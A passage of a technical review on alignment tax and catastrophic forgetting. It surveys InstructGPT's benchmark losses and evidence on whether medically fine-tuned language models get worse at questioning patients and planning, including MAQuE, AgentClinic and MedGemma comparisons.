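# Alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting: what a language model loses when it is fine-tuned on one domain

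## What do "alignment tax" and "catastrophic forgetting" mean?

Suppose a developer trains a general language model further on medical exam questions. The new model scores higher on the exam. But when a patient tells it only that their chest hurts, it immediately names a diagnosis, whereas the original model would have asked when the pain began.

Researchers use two terms for this kind of loss. *Catastrophic forgetting*, the older term by about thirty years, means that a neural network loses abilities it learned earlier when it learns something new. *Alignment tax* comes from a different field, AI safety, where it first meant what developers give up to make a system behave as people want. It now often covers any ability that a model loses through fine-tuning. The two terms can mean the same thing only when writers use "tax" in this broader sense.

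### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining sets the weights. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

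where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $w_t$ for the token that really came next. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the right token.

Continued pretraining uses the same loss on narrower text, such as journal articles and clinical guidelines for a medical model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses this loss, but on prompts paired with example answers, and usually only the answer's tokens count. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks a result, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

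Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to run any of these later stages with fewer computing resources. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the network computes with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, but while $BA$ is in place, the model's behaviour can get worse as well as better.

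Domain fine-tuning is further training of a general model on data from one field, such as medicine or formal mathematics. The starting model is the general model just before this training. Often the company that released it has already trained it with SFT and RL, in which case it can lose conversational habits as well as knowledge.

The later stages of training take far less computation than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), while SFT took 4.9 and the RL model took 60. The first experiments on forgetting, on far smaller networks, gave reason to doubt that so little training would leave most of the model unchanged.

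### The forgotten sums

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add, an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts (1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts (2+1 up to 2+9 and 1+2 up to 9+2) and kept testing it on the ones. Within five trials of the twos, its score on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was 0%.

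Any memory suffers some interference from new learning, so McCloskey and Cohen also compared their network with people. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example), then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People lost the old pairs gradually. After enough new training to bring people down to about 50% on the old pairs, the network's score was close to zero. Yet the network learned both lists easily when they were mixed together, so it had enough capacity for both, and the problem came from learning them one after the other. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights, but none of these fixed it.

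In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) trained networks on items in sequence and then tested whether they could tell those items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also fell or fluctuated as learning continued, whereas people generally get better at this with more study.

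These are extreme cases of the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system must change to learn, but each change puts at risk what it learned before. A lookup table never loses an old entry when it adds a new one, but it cannot generalise beyond its entries. A neural network can generalise because its knowledge shares one set of weights, and French traces forgetting to that same sharing. New training adjusts the weights to fit the new data, without any check that they still fit the old data.

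The follow-up work he reviews suggests two ways in which forgetting is less severe than it first appeared. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost, and found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it very quickly, though later studies found that this was not always so. McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain, and the catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in that domain. Pretraining on text gives a language model something similar, since language is full of regularities. This is a good reason not to apply the 1989 numbers directly to modern systems.

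*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning without losing old skills. But the word "catastrophic" is now used more loosely. In 1989 it meant a fall from a perfect score to zero within fifteen trials, whereas in work on language models it often means that a benchmark score drops by some points but stays well above zero.

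### How the cost of alignment became a loss of ability

The earliest use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worried that making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants might conflict with making it competent. If the safe system costs more or does less, some developers will build the other one. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term generally as "the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI". Under that definition, extra months of research or a bigger computing bill count as alignment tax even if the model loses no ability.

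Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) measured one part of the alignment tax, weaker performance, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their main alignment method was a long prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of up to 52 billion weights with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion weights. The paper's heading for this section, "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", covers both outcomes. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy for models of all sizes, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues also warned that alignment methods more intensive than a prompt might well weaken performance.

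To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-3, which completed text but often ignored instructions. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by human labelers, trained a reward model on the labelers' rankings of answers, and then ran RL against that reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Labelers preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. But RL on its own had made the model worse at several standard tests of language ability, and Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax.

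They also found a partial remedy, a variant of the training that they named PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting away from the SFT model's answers. The new last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, so it keeps training on its old task while it learns the new one. Plain PPO sets this term's weight $\gamma$ to zero. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time.

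These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on the four tests where Ouyang and colleagues emphasize the losses. "Few-shot" prompts included some worked examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
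| | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, % correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

This is good evidence because InstructGPT was fine-tuned from GPT-3. Some of the losses are large. Mixing in pretraining text recovers much of them, but the amount depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. With examples, the SQuADv2 score recovers fully and the DROP score almost fully. Without them, DROP recovers only about 2 of the 14 points it lost.

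OpenAI also tested a model that had gone through SFT but no RL. It scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, far below GPT-3, and 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. The model seems to have still been able to read a paragraph and count, but no longer did so unless the prompt showed it the format, which is hard to describe as forgetting.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the penalty $\beta$ to a hundred times its normal value on a model with 1.3 billion weights. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, probably because the penalty applies only to answers on the new prompts and so gives the model no practice on anything else. When they trained the 1.3-billion model for twice as long with PPO-ptx, its scores on the same two tests started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below.

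### One phenomenon or two?

After InstructGPT, many researchers began treating the tax as a kind of forgetting. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, call it "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue". They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, its scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while its score on common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell. Remedies from research on forgetting, including penalties on weight changes and LoRA, lowered the tax but gave up some of the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, also describe the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting, and measure it as the drop in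 a model's average score on general benchmarks.

The term "alignment tax" is also used more widely. If the damage comes from training a finished model on something new, it hardly matters whether the new thing is politeness or cardiology. Kim and colleagues list clinical reasoning, mathematics and code alongside human preferences as goals for which developers fine-tune a general model. In this wider sense, a medical model's reduced ability to follow instructions is an alignment tax, even though its developers were only trying to align it with medical data.

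There is a decent case for keeping the terms apart. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt alone imposed an alignment tax on small models. A prompt changes no weights, so those models cannot have forgotten anything. Some of the tax also comes from behaviour the model has learned. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions with clear answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instructions to labelers, which favoured humble answers. Such a model will score lower on a test that requires a plain answer, even though it may have lost no knowledge. Forgetting also happens without any alignment, as in the network that lost the sums it had learned.

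Lin and colleagues' remedies, such as early stopping or a penalty on weight changes, keep the new model close to the old one, so they would reduce a learned habit of hedging as well as forgetting. The remedies' success therefore does not show which of the two lowered the scores. Lin and colleagues' case for forgetting is strongest for translation, because it is difficult to see what in helpfulness training would teach a model to translate badly. Even there, a lower score does not show whether the model has lost the skill or has only stopped using it.

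Much of the dispute is about definitions. If "tax" means everything given up for alignment, it is broader than forgetting, but if it means only the abilities lost when training changes the weights, the two overlap almost completely. This report uses *alignment tax* in its wide modern sense, for any ability lost through fine-tuning, including medical fine-tuning. Losses from RLHF specifically are called "losses from RLHF". *Catastrophic forgetting* means that a network lost an ability while learning something new, whether or not the loss is permanent.

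Both terms refer to something a model loses between its starting version and its fine-tuned version. If a medical model questions patients badly, but its starting model did so just as badly, it has not lost that ability. Identifying a loss therefore requires a matched comparison, which tests the fine-tuned model against its own starting model under the same conditions. Another company's general model is not a suitable baseline because it differs from the medical model in far more than the medical training.

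### Interaction tasks, planning tasks and exam questions

The abilities of most concern in medicine are harder to test than reading comprehension. An interaction task is one that a model solves over several turns with a person, a simulated person or a software environment. For example, a model taking a medical history from a patient with chest pain has to find out when the pain started, whether it spreads to the arm and what medicines the patient takes, choosing each question based on the last answer. A customer-service assistant also performs an interaction task when it finds out which order a customer means and looks it up. The lookup is a tool call, which is a structured request by the model to run a search, a calculation or another program.

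In a planning task, the model must choose and order several steps, before or while it acts. A doctor who suspects sepsis normally draws blood for cultures before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can keep the test from detecting the bacteria, but must not delay treatment for long to do so. Similarly, a programmer makes a backup before changing the structure of a live database. Many real jobs require answering questions and planning at the same time, because an answer can change the plan.

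A typical exam question needs neither. It might describe a 58-year-old smoker with crushing chest pain, list the relevant findings and offer five diagnoses. The question's writer has already done the interview and chosen the facts that matter. The model cannot obtain missing facts, and it never has to judge when it has enough information. Questions about the "next best step" come closer to planning, but they require only one step, chosen from a list, and the case does not develop any further.

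The tests in the InstructGPT table have the same limit. In each, the model receives a text and gives one answer. They could show that RL had damaged reading and translation, but a model could lose much of its skill at asking questions or planning without any change in those scores.

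## Do medically fine-tuned models get worse at questioning patients and planning?

Medical fine-tuning probably makes some models worse at questioning patients, but this is not inevitable. On a 2025 benchmark, two medical models questioned patients less well than the general models they most likely came from. Google's MedGemma, however, did better in simulated consultations than its general counterpart. There is very little evidence on planning, and nobody seems to have published a before-and-after test of a medical model on a standard planning benchmark.

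### Exam scores and consultations

Developers often present a medical model's exam scores as a sign that it is ready for clinical use. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei et al., 2024) tests how well those scores predict performance in a consultation. It takes questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and divides the contents of each one among several language models. One plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history. A second reports examination findings and test results on request. A third is given the correct diagnosis and marks the answer. The model being tested plays the doctor, and has 20 turns to question the patient or order tests before it must name a diagnosis.

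Exam accuracy only weakly predicted accuracy in these consultations. Of the seven general models that Schmidgall and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1% of diagnoses correct. GPT-4o got 34.2%, slightly less than the older GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 70B got 4.5%. An experiment with GPT-4 helps to explain why the link was weak. Cutting the number of turns from 20 to 10 reduced its accuracy from 52% to 25%, because it had fewer facts to apply the same medical knowledge to.

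More recent models show the same thing. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 333 cases written by clinicians. The models diagnosed the cases both from a complete intake summary and through conversation, where they could also order tests. From the summary, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-pro scored nearly the same, at about 67% and 64%. In conversation, GPT-5.4 rose to 80% and DeepSeek-v4-pro fell to 29%, a gap of about 50 points.

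*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 90% on MedQA but 41% on the first turn of real patients' conversations. Because the gap is already present on the first turn, it is little evidence about skill over several turns. It may have more to do with the difference between picking an option and writing a full answer that agrees with a physician's.

These results show that a rise in exam scores is poor evidence that a model still questions patients well. The models are all general ones, though, so the results do not show that medical training does harm.

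### Questioning, separated from diagnosis

AgentClinic's score mixes two skills, because the same model questions the patient and makes the diagnosis. A model with a lot of medical knowledge can question a patient badly and still guess right. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two skills with a benchmark called MAQuE (Medical Agent Questioning Evaluation). The model under test only asks the questions, and GPT-5 always makes the diagnosis from the resulting conversation. Differences in accuracy therefore reflect the information each model's questions obtained.

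In MAQuE, GPT-4o-mini plays 3,000 simulated patients from 21 medical departments. The cases come from licensing exams, question banks, medical journals and synthetic records. Gong and colleagues broke each patient's record into small facts, and a patient reveals at most three of them per turn. A consultation lasts at most ten rounds, and the questioning model can end it sooner. Patients also speak vaguely, misremember when a symptom began, or become worried or frustrated. With GPT-4o-mini as both questioner and diagnostician, accuracy fell from 57.6% with basic patients to 51.4% with these more realistic ones.

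Accuracy is one of ten measures. Coverage is the share of relevant facts the model obtains. Role adherence measures whether the model follows its instructions and stays in the role of a doctor, and it falls if the model reveals that it is an AI or lists all its questions at once. Coherence falls when the model contradicts itself or repeats a question. GPT-4o-mini rates these qualities, along with relevance, clarity and empathy, and Gong and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

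The researchers tested three medically fine-tuned models and concluded that medical training does not necessarily improve questioning. They did not compare these models with their starting models, but their results include a likely starting model for two of them. The pairing below is therefore an interpretation of their results, based on the models' families and sizes. The exact starting models are unconfirmed.

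| Measure | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | UltraMedical (medical) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.464 | 0.584 | 0.540 | 0.614 |
| Coverage | 0.187 | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.312 |
| Relevance | 0.708 | 0.834 | 0.915 | 0.911 |
| Role adherence | 0.460 | 0.726 | 0.345 | 0.679 |
| Coherence | 0.585 | 0.824 | 0.608 | 0.832 |
| Clarity | 0.583 | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.648 |
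| Empathy | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| Questions per consultation | 8.1 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Tokens per consultation | 3,984 | 453 | 3,027 | 427 |

Both specialists did worse on accuracy, coverage, role adherence, coherence and clarity. The accuracy gaps are larger than they look, because GPT-5 could already diagnose 40.4% of the patients from their main complaint alone. Qwen2.5's questions added 18 points to that, while HuatuoGPT-o1's added only 6. Llama's questions added 21 points and UltraMedical's about 14. The specialists asked slightly more questions but got less information from them.

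The damage was uneven. UltraMedical's questions were as relevant as Llama's, and its empathy score was much higher, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the reward in its training. The specialists also did well when Gong and colleagues gave every model the same conversations and asked only for a diagnosis.

*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had human evaluators score several models, including the two specialists, on 100 simulated cases without knowing which model had produced which conversation. They reported that HuatuoGPT-o1-7B rarely asked questions and often put its reasoning into its replies. It even switched roles and described symptoms as if it were the patient. UltraMedical-8B asked five or six questions at once, which would be a disadvantage on MAQuE, where a patient reveals at most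 three facts per turn however many questions the doctor asks.

The same raters also found Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unimpressive. It tended to jump straight to a diagnosis and repeatedly broke the rule of asking one question at a time, so HuatuoGPT-o1 cannot have lost much skill at interviewing.

The third specialist model on MAQuE, Baichuan-M2-32B, was trained with RL in simulated conversations. Its role adherence was 0.961, close to GPT-4o's, and it obtained more of the patients' information than the other two specialists. Gong and colleagues did not test an obvious starting model for it, so there is no matched before-and-after comparison.

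### What else could explain the gap?

The two medical models differ from their general partners in more than medical training. Both write out their reasoning before each reply, and Gong and colleagues left this thinking mode on, so the medical models produced seven to nine times as many tokens as their partners.

When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reason step by step before each question, its role adherence fell from 0.940 to 0.769, a drop at least half as large as the gap in either medical pair. Its coherence barely changed, from 0.825 to 0.818, whereas both medical models score more than 0.2 below the models they are paired with. Reasoning step by step could therefore explain much of the medical models' lower role adherence, but probably not their repetition and contradictions.

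Reasoning before replying does not necessarily make a model worse at consultations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote over 11,000 tokens per consultation on MAQuE and still scored 0.964 for role adherence. *MedConsultBench* (2026), which tests models from history-taking to treatment planning, found that they consistently did better with thinking turned on. The problem may be how small models reason, or that reasoning appears in the reply, as the human raters saw with HuatuoGPT-o1.

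If the specialist models learned this habit during medical training, its effects count as alignment tax, but like InstructGPT's hedging, they don't necessarily involve forgetting.

A more serious problem, especially for UltraMedical, is that the medical models may not have been fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If UltraMedical's developers started from an earlier Llama release, part of the gap is the difference between two generations of general models. If they started from a version that had only been pretrained, UltraMedical never received Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's conversational training and could not have lost the skills it taught. The same doubt applies to HuatuoGPT-o1 until someone confirms its starting model.

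Every model on MAQuE also received the same prompt, and a specialist model trained on a single rigid format may do badly with any other. HuatuoGPT-o1 rarely asked questions in Feng and colleagues' test but averaged eight per consultation on MAQuE, so at least some of its behaviour must depend on the set-up.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured how much the set-up can affect scores by running five general models on 107 medical tasks in five harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and when a task ends. The choice of harness, including how well it suited a particular model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Gemma4-26B-A4B, for example, correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in one harness and 77% in another. That 28-point difference is more than twice the accuracy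 gap in either MAQuE pair.

Small technical faults can have similar effects. *Medmarks* (2026) includes a test in which models look up information in patient records. The software could not return a model's earlier reasoning to it between steps, which may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models because they need that reasoning. Comparing a thinking specialist model with a non-thinking general model would be unfair under those conditions, even with identical questions.

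The MAQuE results are still decent evidence that these two medical models question patients worse than comparable general models. The two models come from different families but show the same pattern, and the raters' descriptions fit it. The results are weaker evidence that medical training caused the models to lose this ability.

### Two older comparisons

An earlier result in *REFLECTOOL* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is less relevant than its apparently larger loss suggests. The paper introduced Clinical Agent Bench, a set of 18 medical tasks, and tested several models, including MedLlama3-8B, a medical model, and Llama3-8B, which may be MedLlama3-8B's starting model.

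| Group of tasks | MedLlama3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 59.88 | 63.32 |
| Numerical analysis | 11.61 | 19.87 |
| Data understanding | 23.02 | 35.23 |
| Trustworthiness | 6.07 | 24.06 |
| Overall | 25.14 | 35.62 |

Both models worked without the benchmark's tools, so the comparison does not test tool calls or planning, despite the benchmark's name. MedLlama3 also scored lower on medical knowledge, the one area in which its training should have helped. This suggests a poor fine-tune or trouble with the answer format more than a specific loss of interactive skill. The result is now mostly of historical interest.

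*When Metrics Disagree* (2026) also uses an old model, but it is a proper before-and-after test, comparing Llama-2-7B with the same model after medical fine-tuning with LoRA. The fine-tuned model did much better on measures that count words shared with a reference answer. But GPT-4, used to judge the conversations, preferred the original model for accuracy, comprehensiveness and helpfulness. Neither measure is very reliable. A model can share more words with the reference answer just by repeating clinical vocabulary, and according to the paper, GPT-4 may have favoured smooth conversation over clinical precision. Only ratings by clinicians, which the paper recommends, could settle which model was better.

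### MedGemma: better consultations, lower general scores

The strongest evidence against a general decline is Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which compares medical models built on Gemma 3 with Gemma 3 models of the same size. It tests consultations with the AgentClinic benchmark, using 215 cases from MedQA and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. MedGemma's developers used none of the benchmark's MIMIC-IV cases in training.

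| Test (% correct) | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, MedQA cases | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| AgentClinic, MIMIC-IV cases | 46.0 | 35.2 |
| MedQA exam questions | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Questions about synthetic patient records | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| MMLU Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| Global MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge) | 74.5 | 75.1 |

MedGemma made more correct diagnoses in both sets of consultations. The gain on the MedQA cases could be due to chance, since with 215 cases the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The 10.8-point gain on the hospital cases is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

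The AgentClinic result doesn't show that MedGemma questions patients better than Gemma 3, because MedGemma also made the diagnoses and has more medical knowledge. Its questioning could have become slightly worse, and it could still have scored higher by interpreting the answers better. MAQuE was designed to remove this ambiguity, and running both models through it would be an easy and informative experiment. The AgentClinic result does rule out a large practical loss in this setting, but a small loss could be hidden by MedGemma's better medical knowledge.

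The test conditions also differed slightly, which probably favours MedGemma a little. On the medical tests, Google ran MedGemma at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token, and ran the other models at their default settings. The MedQA score of 87.7 relied on extra computation at test time.

MedGemma 27B may have kept its ability to hold a consultation because of how Google trained it. Google used the same kind of post-training as for Gemma 3, with distillation from a larger model and then RL, and added medical material. If the general material stayed in the mix, as the report implies, training continued to cover ordinary instructions alongside medicine. MedGemma would then be more like a parallel version of the released Gemma 3 than a fine-tuned version of it. Many medical models get their medical training only after general training has finished, so MedGemma's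 result may not carry over to them.

Even so, the 27B MedGemma model lost 7.3 points on MMLU Pro, and the 4B version lost 4.5. The report calls the decreases on general tests minor. That is fair for Global MMLU Lite, where the 27B model lost 0.6 points and the 4B model gained 1.0, but not for a loss of 7.3 points. A medical model can therefore get worse at general exam questions while it improves in consultations. MAQuE suggests the opposite pattern for the other specialists, which is a good reason not to infer one kind of loss from the other.

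In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well models collect a patient's history before an appointment. MedGemma 4B did worse than human clinicians on three of four measures, and they suggested that medical training might have weakened its ability to follow instructions on unfamiliar tasks. However, they did not test its base model, Gemma 3 4B, and MedGemma 4B beat all three of the other small open models on every measure. In Google's report, both MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B had difficulty following the instructions on AgentClinic, so the weakness may have existed before the medical training.

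There is better evidence that MedGemma-4B got worse at a different task, reasoning over real clinical records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that MedGemma-4B and another medical model, m1-7B-23K, both scored below their starting models on this task, even though both had made strong gains on exam-style questions. Because each model was compared with its own starting model, these results show that medical fine-tuning can make a model worse at medical work that differs from its training data, although the tests did not involve questioning a patient.

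### Matched pairs from 2026

Most clinical agent benchmarks from 2026 don't show whether medical fine-tuning makes a model worse at questioning patients and planning, because they leave out either the medically fine-tuned models or the models they were fine-tuned from. KlinikeBench, for example, ranks 31 general models. *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, reports that Baichuan-M2 did best in a comparison that included Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, and suggests that its medical training is the reason. This result favours medical models, but the comparison was not matched.

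The existing matched pairs mostly show improvement. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the medical model KMed-31B with the general model Gemma-4-31B-IT. KMed-31B scored between 12 and 28 points higher on two tests of health conversations and lost at most 0.16 points on four multiple-choice tests. However, at least one of the two conversation tests grades only the model's next reply, so a high score on it does not show that the model can conduct a whole interview.

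Three other research groups trained a general model directly on consultations and then tested it in them:

- Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 3,000 history-taking dialogues. All three improved on most measures, and the 7B and 32B models matched or beat GPT-4.1, the best general model in the test. The 72B model slipped slightly on one measure of diagnosis.
- Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. On 50 new cases, the share of essential topics it asked about rose from 39.7% to 77.5%, and correct diagnoses rose from 26% to 39%. It completed all the required tool calls in 33% of cases, up from 3%.
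- Feng and colleagues trained DoctorAgent-RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on 1,000 dialogues and then by RL with a simulated patient. The reward included a point for each question the patient could answer and a two-point penalty for each one the patient refused. It beat its starting model in simulated consultations and also on HealthBench, a set of health conversations it had not trained on.

So fine-tuning on medical data does not have to make a model worse at questioning patients. But these models were trained in the same skill that the researchers then tested. The question with HuatuoGPT-o1 and UltraMedical is what happens to that skill when the training concentrates on something else.

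After SFT and further RL, Qwen3-4B passed one KlinikeBench case despite making garbled statements late in the conversation. It passed because it asked about every essential topic, completed the required tool calls and reached an acceptable diagnosis, and no part of the score penalised the garbled statements. A before-and-after comparison that counted only topics and tool calls would also have missed them.

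### Planning

There is much less evidence on planning. No published study seems to compare a medical model with its starting model on any of three standard tests: PlanBench, which has models put actions in a workable order; the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool calls; and tau-bench, which combines tool calls with a simulated customer. The clearest loss of tool calling after domain fine-tuning was in a mathematics model.

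AgentClinic is the nearest substitute, since the model, acting as the doctor, must decide which questions to ask, which tests to order, and in what sequence. MedGemma's higher scores there are mild evidence against a serious loss of planning. But the benchmark scores only the final diagnosis, so a model that ordered tests in a wasteful or even dangerous sequence would still get full marks for naming the right disease.

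Newer benchmarks examine the steps a model takes, but they don't compare medically fine-tuned models with their base models. In *MedCTA*, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 18 general models clinical images and a set of tools, without telling them which tools to use. The best model got 31.5% of the final answers right. When the researchers supplied the correct next tool at each step, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3% to 66.4%, so choosing the steps was evidently a large part of the difficulty. They also tested the medical model MedGemma-4B, but only without tools, so its results don't measure this kind of planning.

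MedicalHarness includes 28 clinical workflows that require planning, such as finding every trial a patient could join among hundreds of candidates. These workflows would be too hard to show whether fine-tuning has weakened planning in many current medical models. Gemma4-26B-A4B completed at most about 1% of them in four of the five harnesses, so its score could hardly fall further after medical fine-tuning.

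*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025), which tested models on medical tasks of increasing complexity, recommends that future medical fine-tuning focus more on planning and asking for key information. This suggests that current training neglects these skills, but it does not show that models had them and then lost them.

Feng and colleagues made the only direct comparison that involves planning outside medicine, and it was informal. Human evaluators chatted with several models about medical problems, asked them to plan trips, and had them play roles. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B did well on the medical task, but its other answers were rigid and formulaic, and Feng and colleagues describe a severe decline in its general conversation. BioMistral, another medical model, followed instructions poorly in both medical and general tasks. DoctorAgent-RL stayed as fluent as its starting model and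 could play a patient when asked.

Feng and colleagues describe these findings and give sample dialogues but no scores, and one of the models is their own. The dialogues compare HuatuoGPT-o1 with DoctorAgent-RL, not with the model it was fine-tuned from. The evaluators also complained mainly about how HuatuoGPT-o1 talked, and a travel plan that reads like a template can still work.

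## How much does medical fine-tuning gain, and what does it cost on standard tests?

Several groups have compared medical models with their starting models on the same standard tests, which are easier to score than consultations. In the most careful comparison, most medical models answered medical questions no better than their starting models, and some did clearly worse. Losses outside medicine vary widely. When one group fine-tuned six general models on the same medical data, their scores on an instruction-following test fell by between almost nothing and 24 points.

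### Wins, ties and losses on medical questions

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared ten medical language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights, to the models their developers had started from in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Some were further pretrained on biomedical articles, and others were trained on medical questions and conversations. Thirteen of the tests, including MedQA, require medical knowledge. Another eight involve reading clinical notes, for example to determine whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation means.

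Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score, so Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model separately. They tried up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples on a set of validation questions and kept the best one. Then they measured the difference in accuracy on the same $n$ test questions,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{medical}}(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{general}}(x_i)=y_i]\Big),$$

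where $y_i$ is the right answer to question $x_i$, and each bracketed term is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it does not. To see how far $\Delta$ could move by chance, they redrew the test questions 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the resulting 95% interval lies wholly above zero and loses if it lies wholly below. Anything else is a tie.

| Tests and conditions | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
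|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after SFT on each test | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after SFT on each test | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The highest loss rate, 56.7%, comes from only 30 comparisons, because most of the notes were too long for three examples to fit in a prompt. The knowledge results are more reliable because they come from 89 comparisons.

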